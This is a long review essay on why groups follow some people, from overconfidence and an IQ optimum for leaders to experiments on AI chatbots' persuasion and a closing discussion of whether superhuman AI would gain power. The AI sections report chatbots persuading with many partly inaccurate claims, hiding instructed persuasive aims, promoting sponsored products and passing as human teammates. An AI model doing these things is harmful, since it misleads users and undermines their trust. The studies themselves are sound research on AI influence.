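Some impressions reverse over time. In *Interpersonal and intrapersonal adaptiveness of trait self-enhancement* (Paulhus, 1998), students met in discussion groups seven times. After the first meeting, students with inflated views of themselves seemed agreeable, well adjusted and competent to the others. By the seventh, the others rated them negatively. Most studies of emergence stop after one meeting, and a researcher who had done so here would have reported that self-enhancement makes people popular.

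This result seems to conflict with the MBA study by Anderson, Brion and their co-authors, in which overconfident students still had higher status at the end of term, but the two studies measured different things. In the MBA study, a student who claimed to have heard of Queen Shaddock was overrating his knowledge of history, which may never come up in a business project. Paulhus's self-enhancers overrated themselves more broadly, and such people can be boastful and hostile, which teammates notice whatever the task. Groups may tire of arrogance sooner than they detect overconfidence.

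Bendersky and Shah (2013), in *The Downfall of Extraverts and Rise of Neurotics*, tracked MBA students' status in their teams. At first, teammates expected a lot from extraverts and little from neurotic members. As the teams worked together, extraverts tended to lose status because they contributed less than expected. Neurotic members tended to gain status because they contributed more than expected, possibly out of worry about letting the group down. An experiment in the same paper supported this explanation by showing that people value the same contribution differently depending on who made it.

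This is good evidence that groups revise their first impressions, but it is less clear that the more able members benefit. The teams were correcting a mistake about how much each person would contribute, and effort is easier to see than intelligence. Members who lose some status also don't necessarily end up below those who gain some, so someone who starts confidently may stay ahead.

Early status can last because it affects how the group behaves afterwards. When Kilduff and Galinsky reassembled some of their groups two days later for new tasks, people who had done the short writing exercise about feeling powerful still had higher status, although the feeling had presumably worn off. They had been more proactive in the first few minutes, their teammates had responded, and the pattern had become established. McElroy had proposed this cycle decades earlier.

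Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and Utilizing Expertise in Work Groups*, studied production teams at a large technology company. In teams that had been together longer and shared decisions widely, members judged who was expert mainly by signs related to the task, such as relevant experience. In newer teams where a few people made the decisions, judgments depended more on general signs of social status, such as gender and ethnicity. Time together seems to help members recognize expertise if they see one another exercise judgment, but it helps less if one person took control at the start and the rest have been carrying out instructions since.

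### Leaders assigned at random

None of this shows how much worse a group does when it picks the wrong leader. Ordinary data can't show it either, because good leaders may attract good followers. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each of 249 leaders to six teams. If a leader's teams consistently do better than expected from their members' skills, the leader is the likely reason.

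Each team had a leader and three followers, who communicated by text. They had to solve puzzles such as identifying a rare fish and the virus it had. Everyone received some clues that others had too and some that nobody else had, so no one could solve the puzzle alone. Followers could write only to the leader, who had to draw out the clues, put them together and state how likely each of five answers was.

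Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a team's performance by about .65 standard deviations. The effect was still about .55 after the researchers accounted for the leader's own skill at such puzzles, typing speed and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). A leader one standard deviation above the average solved 53% of the problems, while one equally far below it solved only 10%, barely better than guessing.

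Fluid intelligence, skill at allocating resources and the ability to recognize emotions in faces were among the strongest predictors of success. Emotion recognition had a correlation of .45 with how well a leader's human teams did. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no difference.

How much leaders wrote wasn't reliably related to how well their teams did. Better leaders asked more questions, exchanged more turns with their followers and wrote "we" and "us" more often. So these teams benefited when leaders drew contributions out of others, but not when leaders contributed a lot themselves, which is the habit that most reliably makes people look like leaders. Communicating by text may have exaggerated this contrast, since nobody could hear a confident voice or see a face, and so may the task, which rewarded anyone who collected clues. A team that needs quick decisions in an emergency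 might do better under a leader who talks more and asks less.

The leaders also did the task with AI agents as followers, and those who did well with people tended to do well with the agents (corrected correlation of .81). This makes it less likely that the good leaders succeeded by charming their teams.

Weidmann and colleagues also found that people who overrated their own performance were keener to lead human teams, with a corrected correlation of .27. If two people were chosen at random, the more overconfident one would be keener to lead about 59% of the time. People who judged their own performance accurately led better (.21). Part of this second result may be arithmetic, because people who perform near the top have less room to overrate themselves than people near the bottom.

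In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues compared managers who had put themselves forward with managers chosen by lottery. The self-nominated managers did worse, partly because they were overconfident, especially about their social skills. As in the later study, fluid intelligence predicted how well a manager did.

Nobody voted in these experiments, so they don't show whether a team would have recognized that the volunteers were less capable than they seemed. MBA teams gave overconfident members higher status, which suggests that many teams would not. In a new group with no record to go on, an eager and confident candidate may be a slightly worse choice than someone picked at random.

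## Can someone be too intelligent for others to follow?

Weidmann and colleagues found that leaders with more fluid intelligence ran better teams, but a leader might be so intelligent that the team can't keep up. If Ana is far more intelligent than the other three students on the call, she may skip steps that are obvious only to her when she explains her ranking. The others might then ignore a correct answer.

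An ordinary correlation can hide an effect like this, because it measures how closely the data fit a straight line. Suppose leaders with IQs of 100, 120 and 140 get average ratings of 5, 8 and 5 out of 10. With equal numbers of leaders at each level, the correlation is zero, even though ratings vary with intelligence. In a real company, few leaders would have an IQ of 140, so the correlation would be positive. Someone who saw only this correlation would expect the most intelligent leaders to get the best ratings.

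### Simonton's model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a curve of this kind in 1985, in four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. *Abstracts 1-199* (Simonton) gives the optimum IQ that the models predict, and *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the reasoning.

The simplest model considers only the ability to solve the group's problems. The more members a person outscores, the more will accept that person as the better problem solver. IQ in these models has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, so someone with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of people, someone with 116 outscores 84% and someone with 132 outscores 98%. The gains shrink as IQ rises and hardly matter above about 120, but in this model extra intelligence never makes a person less accepted.

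Simonton then added the assumption that people can follow the reasoning of someone up to 16 IQ points, or one standard deviation, more intelligent than they are. A person's potential followers are therefore the group members who score up to 16 points lower. Someone with an IQ of 108 has the most potential followers, 38% of the group. Above 108, the share falls because scores further above average are rarer.

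The next assumption concerns rivals. More intelligent members can find flaws in a leader's proposals and offer better ones, so Simonton subtracted their share of the group from the share of potential followers. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a person exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z) the share of the group that scores lower than that person. Then

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

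The first bracket is the share of members who are less intelligent but can still follow, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. For a group with an average IQ of 100, the equation gives these results:

| Person's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 124 | 24% | 7% | 17 |
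| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

The exact optimum is the point where the gain from slightly more intelligence equals the loss. Overtaking a rival counts twice, because it turns a critic into a potential follower, while losing a member who can no longer keep up counts once. If z is the person's intelligence in standard deviations above the average and φ is the height of the bell curve, the gain and loss are equal when 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1), which gives z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19. With a standard deviation of 16, that is 19 points above the average, an IQ of 119.

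The curve is quite flat near its peak, so a few IQ points either way make little difference. In this model, even someone with an IQ of 140, who is too intelligent for most of the group to follow, has more influence than an average member does.

Simonton's last assumption is that groups differ in average intelligence, and that a leader's optimal IQ rises and falls with the group's average. In a group with an average IQ of 110, the optimum would be about 129. The optimal gap between leader and group also depends on what the group wants, and is about 8 points if members care mainly about support and good relations and up to 20 in other versions of the model.

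### A test with managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory by collecting ratings of 379 mid-level managers in 30 countries, most of them from seven multinational companies in industries such as insurance, food and telecommunications. Because time was sometimes short, only 171 took the intelligence test, the Wonderlic, which Smith had also used. Their average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111.

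About eight colleagues rated each manager anonymously. Most were subordinates, and the rest were peers and the manager's boss. The companies' personnel departments supplied the names, so managers couldn't pick people who liked them. The questionnaire covered 13 styles of leadership. Ten of them, such as inspiring people, planning strategy and helping subordinates reach their goals, are typical of effective leaders. The other three, such as taking a hands-off approach or stepping in only after something has gone wrong, are typical of ineffective leaders.

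The researchers estimated that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of 106. They added 18 points (1.2 standard deviations on the Wechsler scale they used) to predict that ratings would peak at a manager's IQ of 124. Then they fitted a curve to the ratings, controlling for personality, age, sex, company, country and year.

For eight of the ten effective styles, ratings rose with intelligence and then fell. The average peak was at an IQ of 120, and the difference from 124 was within the margin of error. Colleagues' satisfaction with the manager and their ratings of the manager's effectiveness also rose and then fell, each peaking at 119.

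An analysis that assumed a straight-line relationship would have missed most of this. The simple correlations between test scores and the ten effective styles were only .04 to .18. Across all 13 styles, a straight line for intelligence explained an average of .5 percent of the variance beyond what the other individual traits explained, and allowing the line to curve explained another 3.4 percent.

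Antonakis and colleagues report the slope of the curve, or how steeply ratings change, at different levels of intelligence. At an IQ of 106, the slope was .55, so an extra standard deviation of intelligence (about 12 IQ points among these managers) went with a rise of roughly half a standard deviation in ratings. At higher IQs, ratings declined as intelligence rose, with a slope of −.37 at 124 and −.61 at 128.

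The fall is smaller than those slopes suggest. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so a manager with an IQ of 128 gets about the same rating as one with an IQ of 112, which is close to the sample's average IQ.

The published slopes are also slightly inconsistent with the published peak of 120. The slope of this type of curve changes at a constant rate, so these slopes would reach zero at an IQ of about 117. If the peak is 120, the slope at 128 is closer to −.34. Depending on which figure is right, ratings fall by about .14 to .31 of a standard deviation from the peak to an IQ of 128. That is at most about a tenth of a point on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 4.

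The researchers had also predicted that the most and least intelligent managers would get the highest ratings for the three ineffective styles, but they found no significant relationship between intelligence and any of these styles. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, concludes that very intelligent managers were struggling to use good approaches rather than adopting bad ones. The result also makes a halo effect less likely. If colleagues had disliked very clever managers, they would probably have rated them worse on everything, including the ineffective styles.

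### How strong is the evidence?

Few of the managers scored high enough to show what happens above the peak. Their scores roughly follow a bell curve, which implies that about 38 of the 171 scored above the peak and only about 10 scored above the level that the researchers equate with an IQ of 128. This is too little data to predict how colleagues would rate a manager with an IQ of 150.

Simonton published his theory decades before anyone collected these data, but the researchers may not have planned to test it. In EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2017), Antonakis recalls that he nearly fell off his chair when the pattern in the data matched Simonton's theory, and that he then invited Simonton to be a co-author. If researchers notice a curve and then test for it in the same data, they are more likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

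The predicted peak of 124 also depends on an estimate of the subordinates' intelligence, because nobody tested them. An average of 100 would have given a prediction of 118, and an average of 108, which the researchers also mention, would have given 126. The observed peak of 120 would have looked like a reasonable match for any of these predictions.

Some of the researchers' checks support the curve. It became slightly stronger when they removed an unusual manager from the data. For seven of the styles that had shown a curve, they also predicted each manager's ratings from the data on all the others. Including intelligence in the equation reduced the average error by about 10 percent, which would be unlikely if the curve had only fitted noise.

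Selection could also distort the results, because companies promote people for a mixture of intelligence and social skill. A less intelligent person needs better social skills than a brilliant one to become a manager, so among managers, intelligence might seem less useful than it is. But this wouldn't easily produce a peak in the curve. The distortion should be largest among the least intelligent managers, who needed the most social skill to win promotion, so it should flatten the lower end of the curve more than the upper end.

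More basically, the study doesn't show why ratings fell. According to the theory, subordinates can't follow a very intelligent leader, while intelligent peers and bosses challenge a leader who isn't intelligent enough. The researchers combined the ratings from all three groups and didn't measure how well anyone understood the manager. Subordinates may have found the cleverest managers hard to follow, or they may have found them distant or impatient.

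The study also concerns people who were already managers. Simonton's theory is about influence in groups, which is closer to leader emergence. A curve in the ratings of appointed managers doesn't show that groups would refuse to choose a very intelligent member. The students in Prüfer's study followed more intelligent teammates more often, but she did not report whether this changed at the highest levels of intelligence.

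### Does the optimum move with the group?

In Simonton's theory, the best IQ for a leader depends on the group, which is its clearest difference from the popular idea of a fixed limit. Antonakis and colleagues couldn't test this because they used one estimated average for all the managers' subordinates. A proper test would compare groups with different average scores and see whether the best IQ for a leader differed between them.

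The 2004 meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues allows a rough, indirect test. Across 23 studies, the link between intelligence and leadership was slightly stronger in samples with higher average intelligence (r = .14). If extra intelligence always did harm above an IQ of 120, the link should have been weaker in those samples, because more of their members would have been past that limit. The result fits better with an optimum that shifts from group to group, since each sample would then have its own peak. But with only 23 studies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.3 to .5, so this is only weak evidence.

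An optimum that rises with the group's average intelligence would also explain why a curve is hard to find among students. Smith's students averaged 28 on the Wonderlic, equivalent to an IQ of about 116. Their optimum would then be about 134, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about 12% of any group would score above its optimum. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* notes that very few studies have examined leadership among the gifted.

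There is strong evidence that the general benefits of intelligence have no fixed limit. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* reports on 48,558 people in four American and British studies that followed them from youth. People with higher ability did better on most of the occupational, educational, health and social outcomes the researchers examined. The researchers found no level above which extra ability stopped helping, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only 0.1 percent more of the variance on average.

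This sample is nearly 300 times as large as the group of managers who took the test, but the researchers did not examine how colleagues rate a leader. Both findings could be true if a very intelligent manager gets slightly worse ratings but still has a good career. The larger study makes it unlikely that such ratings greatly harm most intelligent people's prospects.

### Better results, worse ratings

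Antonakis and colleagues stress that coworkers' ratings of a leader might fall while the leader's results continue to improve. Judge and colleagues had already found that leaders' test scores are more closely related to their group's results than to ratings of the leader. They did not report whether the relationship with results changes at high levels of intelligence, so the decline in ratings does not show that performance declines too.

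American presidents may show a similar split. In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, Simonton (2018) reports that one team of researchers took descriptions of 39 presidents from biographical sources and removed identifying details. Another team then chose the adjectives that fitted each description. Presidents who seemed curious, inventive, intelligent and widely interested scored high on "Intellectual Brilliance". These scores had a correlation of .56 with experts' ratings of the presidents' performance. None of the 13 other traits was related to those ratings.

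According to Antonakis and colleagues, the most brilliant presidents won election by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

The evidence from presidents is weaker than the .56 suggests. Intellectual Brilliance covers much more than intelligence, and a biography with the names removed still reflects the biographer's opinion. People credit successful leaders with intelligence, and historians may do the same. Antonakis and colleagues also had too few presidents to test for a curve.

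If the split is real, it could affect who gets promoted. HEC Lausanne, the business school where Antonakis works, notes that middle managers need good ratings from colleagues to advance, while top jobs may depend more on solving strategic problems. Companies could therefore pass over the people best suited to the top jobs. But Antonakis and colleagues cite research showing that people in the top 1% of intelligence are overrepresented among Fortune 500 chief executives, so many of them evidently do reach the top.

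### Why not speak more simply?

One objection to Simonton's model is that it assumes leaders speak at their own level, when a very intelligent person could learn to explain things simply. Teachers do this every day, and someone good at solving problems might be expected to learn it too. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if leaders could simplify their message and everyone accepted it, comprehension would no longer matter and more intelligence would never reduce influence.

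They reply that simplifying may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and may make the speaker seem unsophisticated to more intelligent ones. Another difficulty, Fradera suggests, is that very intelligent leaders may not be able to tell what other people will find hard.

These are reasons to expect some leaders, but not all, to fail. A good explanation can be simple without sounding condescending, and leaders can ask their listeners what they haven't understood. This objection would be even stronger for a machine that could adjust its wording to each listener.

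If clear speech let people follow someone two standard deviations above them instead of one, the equation implies that the share of an average group able to follow a person with an IQ of 132 would rise from 14% to 48%. The optimal IQ would rise only from 119 to 122, but the fall in influence between the optimum and 132 would shrink from about two-fifths to one-fifth. So a peak near 120 doesn't show whether very intelligent leaders lose most of their listeners or only some.

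In Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders*, Antonakis recommends that intelligent leaders use creative metaphors and speak charismatically, as he thinks Barack Obama did. He believes this is the only way they can show their intelligence and still connect with people. He partly concedes the objection by treating the problem as one a leader can overcome.

Paul Sackett, the psychologist whose work lowered estimates of the link between intelligence and job performance, told the magazine that the study should prompt research into what very intelligent leaders do that puts people off. He thought it would be wrong to conclude that companies shouldn't hire such leaders. Researchers could record how managers explain the same decision, test what their subordinates understood, and see whether training managers to speak clearly removes the decline in ratings.

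## Do people follow an AI for its ability or for how able it seems?

An AI system's measured ability is its score on tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions or programming problems. Its perceived ability is how good users believe it is, or how often they prefer its answers to another system's. Most users never see a score for the kind of question they are asking, so they judge the system by the answer they get, as Ben's teammates judge him by what they hear on the call.

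The comparison with human leaders is weaker for the cues people use to judge ability. A person who explains something clearly usually understands it at least a little, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can explain a wrong answer as clearly as a right one. Developers can also train a model on users' ratings, which may make it seem more able without improving its ability. And one model can join a group as several members at once.

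Most experiments with AI also measure something smaller than leadership, such as whether people believe an answer, change an opinion or adopt a phrase. But they can test causes that researchers could only guess at in studies of human leaders. Unlike a person, a model can be made to present itself differently while its knowledge stays the same, and researchers can assign people at random to the different versions.

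### Sounding right and being right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues compared people's confidence in language models' answers with how often the answers were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate.

In a UC Irvine news release (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps between models and the people who use them. The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate models are and how accurate people think the models are. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is 80% sure of every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers to distrust.

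Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to express more doubt when the model was less confident. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their usual explanations didn't convey. This is hopeful because developers can adjust a chatbot's wording to roughly match its chance of being right, which Ben's teammates can't do with his tone of voice.

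Explanations can also give people a false sense that they understand the model itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample is small, but the two changes differ so much in size that the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance.

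Style also affects which models people prefer. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. A model can win votes by being right or by writing longer, better-formatted answers. To separate the two, statisticians can add style to the equation that turns votes into rankings:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + w × (difference in style)

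The weight w measures how much voters reward a style, such as greater length, when quality is equal. For example, suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, but its longer answers would win 57% if the two were equally good. The log-odds are .405 for 60% and .282 for 57%, a difference of about .12, so A would win about 53% of votes if both wrote at the same length.

The Arena's operators published rankings adjusted for style in August 2024. Length had the largest effect of the style features they examined. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B rose. This change in order is evidence that voters had mistaken some style for quality. The adjustment may also remove some real quality, because longer answers are sometimes more complete. The adjusted rankings still measure what users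 prefer, and users may prefer a wrong answer.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasion resembles leadership more than belief in a single answer does, because the speaker is trying to change someone's views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for an average of about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

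They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

| What changed | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher, among models with the same later training |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
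| Open models trained further for persuasion, using a system that scored possible replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |

More computing power, a rough stand-in for general ability, did make models more persuasive. But the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version by as much as the researchers' curve predicts for an increase in computing power of about 160 times. Training for persuasion also made a small model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the far more capable older GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points.

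The number of checkable claims in a conversation seemed to explain much of this. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions. The AI made 22 claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate across all conditions.

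People didn't necessarily find false claims more convincing than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and this didn't make it more persuasive. They conclude that the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of producing so many claims. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction to argue with facts and got a different result. They tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in conversations about the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect on support for a policy from 20 percentage points to 11. Across all the conversations they analysed,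 using more sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people changed their minds.

Not every model, therefore, can reliably persuade people by including many facts. One possible reason the findings disagree is that the two teams measured different things. The 2025 experiments counted claims, while the later study had an AI rate the prominence of evidence on a five-point scale, which may not distinguish ten claims from thirty.

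The evidence on general ability is also mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were much better at changing opinions. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in the study by Chen, Kalla and Le, although xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge.

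Range restriction may explain part of this conflict. In the 2025 experiments, the largest models were trained with more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, and ability clearly helped. But among models that companies had trained in their own ways, most of them large, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. The leading models are all able enough to argue about the minimum wage, so differences in training and style can easily outweigh differences in ability.

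### Why experts lost to a faster writer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and received larger bonuses if they did well against the AI.

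| Persuader | Average change in opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | About 14 |

Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

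The slower AI had as much knowledge as the faster one but almost a third less influence. So people were responding to how much ability the AI displayed, just as groups tend to choose their more talkative members as leaders. They weren't necessarily fooled, because shorter messages also contain fewer good arguments, which gives people less reason to change their minds.

The findings on accuracy are stronger evidence that appearance matters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If they were following the AI for its knowledge, true claims should have persuaded them more.

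The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, an increase of 54%, which implies they ended up making between four and five. They were as persuasive as the slower AI, which made more than twice as many claims. The debaters must have been doing something else well, perhaps choosing better arguments or responding more closely to what the other person said.

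Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation with a chatbot therefore had little of the lasting influence that a leader has over a group for months or years. Regular conversations might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

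AI can also influence what people do. In a further experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence. In the experiments behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people could sign real petitions after talking with an AI. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of that work, conversations dense with information, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

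### AI members of a group

An AI in a group has to compete with other members for influence, whereas a chatbot that talks with one person has no rivals. The group setting is therefore closer to the situation of someone trying to become a leader.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 24 an abstract shape to describe. Each group had 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 AI agents among its 24 members. In each of 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs. Each wrote a description, then saw their partner's and a score for how similar the two were. There was no correct description, so members could succeed only by converging on the same one.

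With three agents, the group ended up agreeing slightly more than an all-human group did. With eight or twelve, it agreed less, because neither side fully adopted the other's way of describing the shape. With eighteen, agreement was high again, but the humans had moved towards the agents. The final descriptions used everyday comparisons, such as a sitting rabbit, where people had led, and listed triangles and squares where agents had led.

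Consistency helped the agents gain influence in a task with no right answer. They started with similar descriptions because they were copies of the same model, and they changed theirs less than people did. When the researchers told the agents to keep to their own descriptions, the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions increased relative to their influence on the words.

Ability still mattered. When the researchers replaced the model with a weaker one, the agents had less influence and the humans converged more easily among themselves. Nobody had judged the stronger model to be more able, but it had more influence in this game because it could keep its descriptions consistent from one round to the next, which the weaker model couldn't.

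After the game, people reviewed some of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human or AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. They were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing when the wording was close to the rest of the group's. In the group with eighteen agents, people were instead more willing when they thought the partner was an AI, although they agreed less with the final description.

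Chen and colleagues interpret this as initial resistance that gives way to pressure to conform. That is plausible, but the evidence compares different groups rather than the same people over time. Each condition seems to have had only one group, and the group with eighteen agents had just six humans. People's dislike of a description may also have led them to guess that it came from an AI.

In many online groups, people don't realize that a member is an AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues put AI agents into text chats with teams of three without telling the 786 human participants (*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 2026). Participants identified 32% of AI teammates as AIs but also mistook 28% of human teammates for AIs, so they did little better than guessing.

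The agents' manner affected trust more than whether a teammate was human or AI. On a seven-point scale, people's trust averaged 5.47 for human teammates and 5.22 for AI teammates. Changing the agents' conversational style made a difference of .7 points, from 4.87 for agents that questioned and disagreed to 5.57 for supportive ones. Trust is not the same as perceived ability, however, and a team may trust someone it wouldn't follow.

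*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 905 people, which found that an AI agent's style can affect the whole team. Teams spent ten minutes discussing a survival exercise, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Agents that kept disagreeing made the discussion worse and left people feeling less safe to speak up, while supportive agents improved the discussion. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well people could detect the AI. The agents influenced how teams worked together, but this doesn't show that teammates would have accepted their decisions.

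A more assertive AI doesn't necessarily do better in a group. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models played Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to identify them through discussion and voting. A questionnaire given before the games scored each model as more persuasive or more compliant. The moderately persuasive models won 40% to 51% of their games, and the more compliant ones won 54% to 57%.

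This is weak evidence against the value of seeming able. Each model played only 72 games, so chance could easily move its win rate by six percentage points. The best of the moderately persuasive models won only two games fewer than the worst of the more compliant ones. The "persuasive" score measures how assertively a model answered a questionnaire, not whether other players believed it. Attracting attention is also a disadvantage in Werewolf, but an advantage when a group is looking for a leader. Nearly all the players were AIs, and humans took part in only 20 games, one per game, so the study provides little evidence about whom people follow.

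### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

If people followed an AI only because they mistook it for a human expert, labeling it as an AI should reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this in July 2026, just before a European Union rule requiring such labels took effect. In it, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with the same chatbot about a policy it was trying to promote. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and some also saw that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that aim.

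| What people saw | Increase in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI" label | 13.1 points |
| "AI" label and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

About 98% of people who saw no AI label already knew they had been talking to a chatbot, which is probably why the label made no meaningful difference. Learning the chatbot's aim halved its influence, and people reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments.

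The chatbot had the same ability and instructions in all three conditions, so about half of its usual effect depended on what people believed about its motives or, in the terms used for human leaders, on how the speaker seemed. The real reduction could be smaller if some people were unwilling to admit that the chatbot had persuaded them after reading that it would try. Even with a full warning, the chatbot still changed opinions by about as much as the professional canvassers did in the experiments with human experts, although the two studies used different issues.

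Labels matter more when people have to decide how to treat the AI. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers told people, sometimes falsely, whether their partner was a human or a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew that they were bots. People may feel less obliged to return a machine's favours, even though they may find a good argument about taxes just as convincing from a machine.

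Telling people about an AI's motives doesn't always help either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped with a chatbot that promoted certain products. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning that some products would be promoted, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without them. About 22% did with an ordinary search page. Shoppers already expect a shop to try to sell them things, so they may have learned little from the label, just as people who know they are talking to a chatbot learn little from an AI label.

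## Does the finding weaken the case that a superhuman AI would gain power?

People who argue that AI could escape human control often reason that humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a machine far more intelligent than any human might gain power over humans. Sceptics answer that intelligence doesn't reliably bring power even among people, and the weak correlation between intelligence test scores and leadership seems to support them.

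### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in 2024 that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system will want to take control. He said this is false even among humans, since "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a social media post in which he wrote that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. In another post, quoted by Futurism, he wrote that leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves and asked why anyone would feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

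LeCun mainly argues that the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. He thinks humans evolved it because they live in hierarchies, and he says orangutans lack it because they aren't social. He expects developers to build AI systems that are like a brilliant staff member who doesn't want the top job. When TIME's interviewer asked what would happen if someone built an AI that did want to dominate, LeCun answered that better-behaved AIs would take it down.

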